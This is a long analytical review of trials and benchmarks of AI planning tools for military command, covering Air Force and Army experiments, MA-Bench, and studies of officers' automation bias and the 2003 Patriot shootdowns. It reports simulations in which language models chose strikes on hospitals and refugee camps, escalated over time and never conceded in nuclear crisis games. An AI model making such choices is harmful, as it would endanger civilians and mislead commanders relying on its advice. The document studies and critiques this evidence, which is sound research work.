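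The latest round was under way on 23 July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), and the Air Force announced it in September. A Space Force officer led a crew of Air Force battle managers through baseline runs and then through runs with the companies' tools. The scenario's designers changed the rules of engagement partway through. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software measured each run live and immediately showed the results to operators and vendors, but she gives no performance figures. Instant results help a company improve its product but also let it tune the product to the test, so a fair score would need problems the company had not seen.

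Ohlund wants future rounds to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be closer to real command but harder to score, because several viable options might carry very different levels of risk.

### Army trials

The US Army has published smaller trials, and one of the oldest used a stronger method than any the Air Force has described. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of CADET, a program the Army began funding in the 1990s. CADET used hand-written military knowledge instead of machine learning. It turned a commander's rough sketch of an operation into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, likely enemy reactions, losses and fuel.

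Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether officers or CADET had made them. The researchers disguised some of each kind as the other, in case the judges disliked the look of either. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the officers' plans 4.4. Kott and colleagues call the difference insignificant. But each judge received only four packages, so there were at most 36 gradings, and these varied so much that the trial could have missed a true difference of a whole point.

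By their account, three or four officers usually need two to eight hours for this work. CADET took about 20 seconds, and one person then spent 5 to 30 minutes reviewing and correcting the plan, roughly a twentieth of the usual time. In a second test, eight officers using CADET and other aids finished much faster than eight without them and produced plans of similar quality. The faster team may simply have been better, since the test compared only two teams.

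Language models have since made such trials easy to set up. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a contest between two teams carrying out the second step of the planning process. Fourteen students worked by hand for about five hours. Two students using AI agents on a Palantir platform took two hours, half of it spent setting up the agents. The manual team therefore used about 70 hours of labour and the AI team used 4.

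The instructor and the student rated the AI team's briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. They were grading their own trial and gave no scoring procedure. They also treated the human briefing as perfect, so the AI team could lose marks for differing from it but not gain any for improving on it, even though they thought the AI team's mission statement was clearer. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which are far behind current ones. Newer models can draw diagrams, so the 60 percent figure is probably out of date. The labour saving is the more durable result, although the human team were students, who work slowly because they are there to learn.

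In the most realistic Army account, three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a rotation at the Fort Polk training centre. The account has no comparison group. Their staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each, within the one-third of the available time that the Army's rule allows. For one order, the plans officer talked through the operation for 20 minutes, and half an hour later software had turned a transcript into a draft in the correct format.

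The captains believe that most brigades are slower, but they do not give other brigades' times. They also did not use AI to devise courses of action, the part of planning that DASH 3 tested. Officers did that at the map with the commander, while software searched documents, drafted text and kept the timelines consistent. Their result therefore supports the claim that AI saves clerical time, but has little bearing on whether AI can devise a good plan.

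### The time it takes to check

All of these trials relied on people to catch the software's mistakes, and the fastest published times don't include that work. If a person needed two minutes to check each option in DASH 2, checking 6,000 options would take 200 hours. Even checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the crew needed to write three options unaided.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the software, because with it the staff ends up with ten checked options instead of three unchecked ones. Checking the crew's own three options for two minutes each would raise the unaided total to 22 minutes. Fewer than half of the human options passed in DASH 3, which strongly suggests that people's plans need checking too.

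A higher share of viable options saves time only if the staff stops checking once it has enough of them, rather than checking all ten. If a share p of the options is viable, the staff must check k/p options on average to find k viable ones, or 3/p to find three.

| Share of options that are viable | Options to check | Time at 2 minutes each | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6.0 | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
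| 70 percent | 4.3 | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90 percent | 3.3 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 97 percent | 3.1 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |

If each check takes two minutes, the software is faster than the crew's 16 minutes even when half of its options are bad. About 94 percent or more of the options must be viable for it to be faster with five-minute checks. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that a weapon suits a target, but CADET's users needed at least five to review and correct a plan for a large unit. Kott and colleagues also found that people had trouble following a detailed schedule they had not written.

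Viability matters more for the mistakes that get through. If a checker rejects only half of the faulty options, about 18 percent of the options that pass will be faulty at 70 percent viability, compared with only 1.5 percent at 97 percent viability. A checker could miss half because subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct, according to Breaking Defense. At Fort Polk, the captains' colleagues found wrong unit names, phase lines (the map lines that coordinate an advance) in reverse order, invented control measures and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes, all in polished prose. A long run of good options may also make people check less carefully, one form of automation bias.

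Software can also add to what staff have to read. Small Wars Journal describes another Army staff exercise in which summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20 once an officer used a language model to write them. Some of the extra pages were useful.

Developers could reduce the burden by having a second program test every option for fuel, range and weather and show people only the best few. The benefit would depend on whether the second program caught faults that the first had missed. To measure the net effect, a trial would have to time crews from when they received a problem to when they approved a plan, and score only the approved plans. The closest published figures are the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 and Sochia's estimate from MASH, but neither comes with a score for the plans that people finally chose.

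## Tests of language models as military planners

The Air Force tested tools that software teams had built and adjusted for particular decisions. Other researchers give a language model a planning problem without a staff to assist it and grade its response. These studies are easier to repeat, but their results quickly become outdated because companies replace their models within months.

### Mission analysis as an examination

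*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., October 2026) is the most detailed test of operational planning. It tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step before a staff drafts any plans. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. For each crisis, a model received ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, some of them incomplete or contradictory. It then had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings, including tasks, assumptions, risks and the information the commander still needs.

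In the Gulf Guardian crisis scenario, the United States has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. The commander must also prepare plans for regime change, but not act on them. A good brief states that the no-fly zone and the regime-change plans must be kept separate, because mixing them would support the charge that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion.

The experts turned such points into 1,257 yes-or-no requirements. Meeting a critical requirement earns 9 points, an important one 5 and a useful one 2. The list also contains traps, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and a brief loses 5 or 9 points for each one it falls into. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the points available. For example, if a list had three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one 9-point trap, a brief that met all three requirements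 but fell into the trap would score (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 graded the items with access to the list but not the documents. As a check, four qualified planners graded 190 of the same items. GPT-5.6's grades matched the planners' majority grade 78 percent of the time, and matched each planner's grades about as often as the planners' grades matched one another.

| Model | Items right | Score | Traps per brief |
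|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 percent | 0.574 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58 percent | 0.540 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 percent | 0.514 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56 percent | 0.505 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 percent | 0.485 | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 percent | 0.428 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44 percent | 0.370 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 percent | 0.340 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38 percent | 0.302 | 4.5 |

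Each score has a margin of error of about 0.08 because the test used only ten crises, so models with adjacent scores are not clearly different. The share of items right slightly overstates performance, since a blank answer would get 12 percent for avoiding every trap. The best model made 59 percent of the points it should have made. The best score is probably already out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 more than its older GPT-5.4, and several of the companies have released newer models since the test.

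### What the models left out

The models made 58 percent of the points that a single document stated, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that required a judgment. These groups are not cleanly separated. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues class the need to separate protection from regime change as a judgment found in no document, yet the background paper they print says that the planning "must be held apart, in fact and in perception". Still, every model made the largest share of points in the first group and the smallest in the third.

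About 60 percent of the missed points were absent altogether, and fewer than 2 percent were wrong or unsupported. In Gulf Guardian, one table named seven governments that had offered help. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners". An officer who checked each sentence of that brief against its source would find nothing wrong, but a staff could not tell from it which governments to contact. Finding an omission requires someone who knows the documents well, so it takes longer than checking what is on the page.

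The models did best on constraints, where they made 72 percent of the points, and worst on the information a commander will need for later decisions, where they made 31 percent.

Some omissions came from the word limit. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, the average score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. Under the limit, 27 of its 30 briefs had run too long and lost their endings. The main ranking therefore partly reflects how well each model kept to length. This is fair to test, because commanders do not have time for long briefs, but it is a different skill from identifying what matters. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter also cut off nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence, all in two of the ten crises. Without those nine, it scored 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5.

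The trap counts are the least reliable figures. On the 22 most serious traps for which the four planners reached a majority, the planners judged that the brief had made the mistake about 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for GPT-5.6. Confusing wording explains part of this gap, and the researchers corrected thirteen items before the main test. The traps also hardly affect the scores, because an average crisis offers about 720 points. Two of the worst mistakes lower a score by only 0.025, though either might ruin an operation.

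No human staff took the test, because writing one brief takes a planning team a week or more. A score of 0.57 could therefore be better or worse than a human staff's. Officers would not necessarily score close to 1, since fewer than half of the options that people wrote in the Air Force's DASH 3 trial were viable.

Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which also builds planning systems for the Pentagon. The company benefits if models look inadequate without such a system. But it has released the documents, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so anyone can check the grading.

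### From mission analysis to courses of action

In 2024, Goecks and Waytowich presented COA-GPT, which uses a language model to write the plan itself. They gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, had it generate courses of action and judged these by how they fared in a simulated battle. Simulation catches plans that read well but lose, which a list of requirements can miss. But the result depends on what counts as winning. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decisions, warns that a program scored on enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of attrition that American commanders made when they counted bodies in Vietnam. COA-GPT now shows only that the method can work, because newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 Turbo.

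Several teams have since designed larger systems, but the designs alone don't show how well the systems would perform. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), co-written by Ji-il Park of South Korea's defence ministry, describes one design in which separate programs read images, text and sensor data and merge them into a map of the enemy. The map shows observed units in solid lines and units guessed from enemy doctrine in dashed lines, which would help staff see which units are unconfirmed. Another program generates plans for both sides, plays them against each other and recommends one.

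In the blueprint, the same model may write both the enemy's plans and the friendly ones. A tactic the model fails to generate would then be missing from both sides of the game, and the recommended plan would look safer than it is. Only a test could measure this weakness. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate every possible option if it has the right data, but they support this with an illustrated example of a battalion attack and no measurements. They also note that there is little public evidence on how well complete systems of this kind work.

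*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a working part of a scenario generator, built with GPT-4o, that plots where units will be at given times in an exercise and drafts the section of the order describing their movements. GPT-4o confused directions and the relative positions of places when the map was described in words, and it also struggled with detailed map images. It reasoned better with simple drawings that showed only the relevant units, routes and obstacles. Newer models are more capable and may need less help, but the finding is a reason for caution about text-only tests, since military staffs do much of their planning on maps.

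The best-tested of the 2026 designs comes mainly from Zhengzhou University in China. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) divides the work among several AI agents. One explores routes, one assesses the situation, one coordinates the units, and another checks limits such as weapon range and ammunition before the plan runs in a combat simulator. The resulting plans improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut losses and other costs by 41.7 percent, compared with plans that a language model wrote in one step.

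The team also built an opponent that predicts where the attacker's most important units will go and moves its defences and fire to meet them. Most simulators use an enemy that follows a fixed script. The new opponent suppressed the attacking side 31.8 percent more than a rule-based one did, which suggests that tests against scripted enemies make plans look better than they are. The comparison provides little evidence about human staffs, because the baseline was another program. The attacking side also had to follow its plan exactly, whereas a real force would change the plan once the enemy reacted.

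### Time savings claimed for doctrine-trained models

Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) report the largest time savings in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*. They state that GIPFEL-I, a model trained on doctrine, campaign histories and think-tank reports, cuts strategic planning from 180 days to between 45 and 72, a reduction of 60 to 75 percent.

The paper describes no trial that timed a staff with and without the model, and a saving of at least 60 percent was one of the targets set beforehand. The range also assumes that planning would otherwise take 180 days, the slowest case in the paper's estimate of 120 to 180. A staff that went from 120 days to 72 would save only 40 percent.

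The reported times are for one narrower task, checking a plan against doctrine, which took 12 minutes with the model and 240 minutes by hand. This saves less than four hours in a planning process that lasts months.

The quality scores are also hard to rely on. Senior officers gave GIPFEL-I's plans an average of 8.42 out of 10, against 7.89 for human plans, 6.91 for Claude 2 and 6.73 for GPT-4. The panel had 47 officers, and 47 officers with the same ranks and average experience had annotated the training plans. If they were the same people, the model was trained on its judges' own preferences. The forecasting test used decisions made between 1945 and 2020, but the training texts ran to 2026 and could have contained the outcomes. Newer models overtook GPT-4 and Claude 2 long ago. The team has withheld GIPFEL-I, so nobody else can repeat the comparison, and the claimed saving remains unverified.

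### Unlawful targets and missing options

A complete and feasible plan can still include unlawful actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports results from October 2025 on whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would choose such actions. Each model played 30 simulated air wars. In each war, six copies of the model each led an unnamed country for 14 turns and could choose three of 30 actions per turn. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or a power station.

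Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian strike in 67 percent of its simulated wars, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 17 percent. They averaged 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9 civilian strikes per war, respectively. A war contained up to 252 actions, and a program that picked at random would have chosen about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models mostly avoided them. But one deliberate attack on a hospital can be a war crime, and a military staff that received hundreds of recommendations from these models would have to watch for the rare unlawful one.

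The choices grew more harmful as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or mixed-use strike an estimated death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimated toll of the strikes chosen rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing only a single recommendation would not show this increase.

He also set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East to look for regional bias. Location made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes. Gemini 2.5 chose about 1.8 times as many mixed-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, but most other regional differences were not significant. The test included ten wars per model in each region, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

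The set-up probably made the models more aggressive than a staff tool would be. Half of the available actions were strikes, and the models played national leaders with the power to order them. No people played the same simulated wars for comparison. Newer models have since surpassed all three models tested.

Studies of simulated crises also raise the concern that models may leave restrained options out of their advice. Rivera and colleagues, whose software Drinkall adapted, found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from options ranging from surrender to nuclear war. Over 329 turns, no model made a concession or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. If models behave the same way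 as advisers, a staff that asks one for a list of options may never see one that involves concession or withdrawal.

Time limits changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the percentages are rough, but testing a model without a deadline would have badly misled a commander about its advice under one. The games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models not to back down. Newer models have since overtaken these three and may not behave the same way.

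### From a written score to a campaign

A high score on a written test might not mean better results in war. The enemy described in MA-Bench's documents never learns of the plan or reacts to it. The adapting opponent from Zhengzhou shows that reactions make a large difference even in a simulator, where the enemy can use only the weapons and moves programmers gave it.

The graders also know what doctrine requires, but because nobody fought Gulf Guardian, they cannot know whether the briefs with higher scores would have led to a better operation. A model would get no credit for working out an explanation the experts had not thought of, which is the kind of guess critics say machines cannot make.

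There will be too few wars to establish how a model's test scores relate to the outcomes of real campaigns. If good software raised a force's chance of success in a campaign from 50 to 60 percent, a valuable gain, researchers would need nearly 400 campaigns planned with the software and as many planned without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They can simulate that many campaigns, but the reliability of the results depends on how accurate the simulator is.

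The test inputs are also cleaner than those in war. The experts who wrote the crisis scenarios deliberately included gaps and conflicting figures, but they labelled unconfirmed reports and made sure the documents supported the answers they wanted. A staff at war receives late reports, duplicates and unlabelled reports planted by the enemy.

Some of these differences put the models at a disadvantage, since they had one attempt, no tools and no chance to ask an officer what the commander meant. A staff that used the same model for a day, asked follow-up questions and pointed out what it had missed would probably get a better brief than the test produced.

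### What a test of planning agents would need

The Department of War launched its Agent Network in June 2026 and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In August 2026, Richard, Frase and colleagues examined how much such testing could establish. Their paper, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind the usual methods, and argues that AI agents weaken all of them.

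Testers make four groups of assumptions that may not hold for AI agents. First, they assume they can define in advance what a system will do and what information it will receive, but an agent chooses its own sources and tools as it works. Second, they assume the system stays as it was when they tested it, but an agent with a memory can change from week to week without any update. Third, they assume parts that work separately will work together, but two agents may write plans that are each sound and yet need the same bridge at the same hour. Fourth, they assume a person can supervise the system, which becomes harder as agents pass work to one another faster than anyone can follow.

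Richard and colleagues distinguish evidence from the argument that connects it to a claim. For example, an army might claim that an agent will not send convoys through minefields and offer 500 successful test runs as evidence. The army must also show why the test runs resemble conditions at the front. According to the review, this argument is the weakest part of the case for agents. A test programme can follow every required procedure and still lack it.

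They think testers can support narrower claims once the methods mature. An army could limit an agent to a defined mission, such as planning resupply for one division from named databases. Testers could then examine every step the agent took to reach a plan, including which documents it opened and which it ignored, because it may have reached a sound plan by a lucky guess. Separate software could block any plan that breaks a fixed rule.

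Testers would also have to repeat each problem many times and report how much the answers vary. In Gulf Guardian, one brief by Claude Opus 5 left out the seven governments, while another by the same model, from the same documents, named them all. If an agent produces no dangerous plan in 300 independent runs, testers can be fairly sure that it produces one less than 1 percent of the time, but only under the conditions they tested.

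Because some of the evidence can come only from use, Richard and colleagues want armed forces to introduce agents in stages, keep measuring them in service and give each test result an expiry date, so that approval lapses unless someone renews it. They do not assess whether people can supervise the agents, which would take experiments with the officers who use them. Testers must also know how well an agent performs before they can tell whether an officer trusts it too much or too little.

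## How officers use machine advice

An officer may accept bad advice from software, which can be a sign of automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. The evidence on both comes from war games, survey experiments and accident inquiries, but little of it concerns experienced officers planning real operations.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

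On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a war game about US Army forces in the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that had Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked Donovan for a plan.

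The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf blame automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears.

People also anchor on each other's proposals, so a confident colonel with the same flawed plan might have delayed the team just as long. The game had no comparison team that got the plan from a person. The player's remark is more direct evidence of automation bias because the player cited the machine as the reason, but only one person made such a remark, and teammates had already seen the problem by then.

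In an exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training used the AI software Donovan while writing a US policy for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students did not bring it up, and it did not appear in Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that such models cannot reason abductively, because nothing in the model's data made Taiwan relevant. That explanation is doubtful, since GPT-4o was trained on a vast amount of text, including much that discusses China and Taiwan together. The omission is more likely due to what the students asked. The lead facilitator had also noticed students leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news, which suggests that they would have missed it without the software too.

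The strategists' final policy was far less aggressive than the one Donovan first recommended, so they evidently did not just adopt its answer. This counts against a general claim that a machine's first proposal locks in a group's thinking.

Some of these findings concern GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Rerunning the same scenarios would show whether a current model respects the resource limits or mentions Taiwan. Better software may not change the player's deference, since that is a finding about people. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They advise planners to think about a problem before asking the software, to make models fail during user training so that users see the models' limits, and to stop using the software whenever they no longer understand their own plan.

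### An experiment in nine countries

The largest experiment on the subject, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

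In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI program or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. It was about 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. By their explanation, people with no background are wary of AI, while people with some background trust it before they have learned where it fails.

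Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every practice round right. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds and when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

But about half of the advice was correct, so many switches turned a wrong answer into a right one. The curve shows who is easily persuaded, but it is more useful for an army to know who can tell good advice from bad. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at this. The share of their switches that were improvements rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background increased.

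### Cadets with and without advice

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

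Those percentages include trials with correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The true gap may be wider, because the public more often started with the wrong answer and so had fewer right answers to abandon.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this conclusion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 percent of rounds included AI advice, which should give about 519 trials with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the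 cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. If cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, 77 percent of the time, then in about 200 of their 229 "rejections" the cadet kept a correct answer that the software had confirmed.

The result on wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making, but concede that they cannot prove it. In their model, AI background made no significant difference once they had accounted for whether a person was a cadet. Cadets may also have tried harder, since the director of their course invited them and they earned a small bonus in marks for taking part. The public took the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

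Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent otherwise. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the "tested" advice was wrong as often as the rest. Trusting tested software more is sensible only if the army describes its software honestly, and cadets who do so could be easier to mislead with a false label.

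An Australian experiment found that machine advice made no difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe how 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short films as if through the sight of a remote weapon. In each film, a stranger approached friendly soldiers, carrying a gun or something harmless such as a phone or camera. The cadets were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. The advice came as labels on some of the films, like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

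Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they saw and gave the labels no significant weight. This could be under-reliance, but it could also be sensible, because a "rifle" label adds little for someone who can already see the rifle. The cadets watched 12 films each and made 972 decisions in total, so a difference of a few percentage points between correct, incorrect and missing labels could have gone undetected.

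Both groups of cadets had a picture that usually contained the answer. A staff officer reading a machine-written campaign plan has no such picture, so the War College game is the closer parallel, though it involved only one team.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys of senior officers cover the people who will decide how to use these systems, but they record opinions, not behaviour. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the Army War College surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. In the conjoint experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), each officer rated nine imaginary systems that varied at random in nine features, such as precision, purpose and casualties, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust.

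On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision offered and 0.59 for those with the lowest. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and protecting troops (0.66) than for strikes. Trust was higher when systems had some human control, caused fewer civilian deaths, contributed more to the mission and, especially, were subject to international regulation. Use of AI by rivals such as China was not among the main influences Lushenko found, though he had expected it to raise trust.

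He presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, but the officers read about a new AI-enabled technology that the Army used in a large war. That technology is closer to a weapon or sensor than to a program that advises a general. The officers' answers also depended on each system's precision and casualties, which the survey gave them but a commander would seldom know before having to judge a tool.

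Trust may also affect use less than such surveys suggest. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust. They may do so because superiors have ordered their unit to use AI, or because nothing better is available. An approval rate therefore does not measure how carefully anyone examined the advice.

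Opinions of machine advice also change with use. Participants in the Air Force's DASH trials said their trust in the software had grown, which is good only if the software is reliable.

### When to follow a machine

Over-reliance and under-reliance can both appear because the right amount of trust depends on who is more accurate, the person or the machine. Suppose a person is right in a share p of cases and a machine in a share m, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right in this share of cases:

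m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)]

When a cadet is right 77 percent of the time and a machine is right 90 percent of the time, the machine will be right in about 73 percent of their disagreements, so the cadet should usually switch to its answer. If the machine is right only half the time, as in the aircraft experiments, it will be right in 23 percent of their disagreements, and the cadet should ignore it. Participants in the experiments did not know how accurate the advice was, so they had to guess whether to follow it.

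Officers who always follow a machine that is more accurate than they are get the best average result but also follow all its mistakes. Following wrong advice is therefore not always a sign of bias. It is still a serious problem for human approval, because an officer who can do no better than defer will catch none of the machine's errors. To catch them, the officer needs information the machine lacks, such as a radio call from a unit on the spot.

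There is also evidence that people check advice less carefully after a long run of good advice. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Time pressure may also reduce checking. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will increasingly follow AI advice without scrutiny when rushed, but it offers no new data, and nobody has tested the prediction on junior leaders in the field.

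### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces have decades of experience with machine advice from automated air defence. The American Patriot missile system, which entered service in the early 1980s, uses software to classify what its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably so. In the other two, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

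The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The software used very broad criteria, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.

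The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired at a returning British jet. They had followed the rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the jet was British.

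Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until a person made the launchers ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the Patriot missile homed in on the F/A-18.

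A summary of the official investigation, quoted in Newdick (2026), *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, adds that two batteries and the command centre had matching reports, which made the operators increasingly confident that the missile was real. This agreement was weak evidence because the batteries' errors were not independent. In this account, the command centre ordered the launch, whereas Hawley says the officer never intended one. In both accounts, a person was involved before the shot and did not prevent it.

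### Rare errors and routine drills

The software could be almost always right about aircraft and still leave crews with a high risk of error each time it reported a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine missiles at areas that Patriots defended. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 20,000, it would have made about two such errors. Two errors in 11 engagements is 18 percent, the rate that alarmed the Army.

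The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not skies crowded with friendly aircraft, and called for more operator control. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley blames the Army more than the crews, who he argues largely did what it had taught them to do. Tests before the war had shown that the software misclassified some aircraft, but training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions.

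Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in showing that they were predictable. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently criticised the same habit of trusting the software.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is officially in.

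After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for permission, so the organisation went from trusting its software too much to barely using it. No more missiles came, so the new rule was never tested in that war. The Army later taught operators to question the software's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. By 2017, however, Hawley reported that courses were not much longer and that crews still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script.

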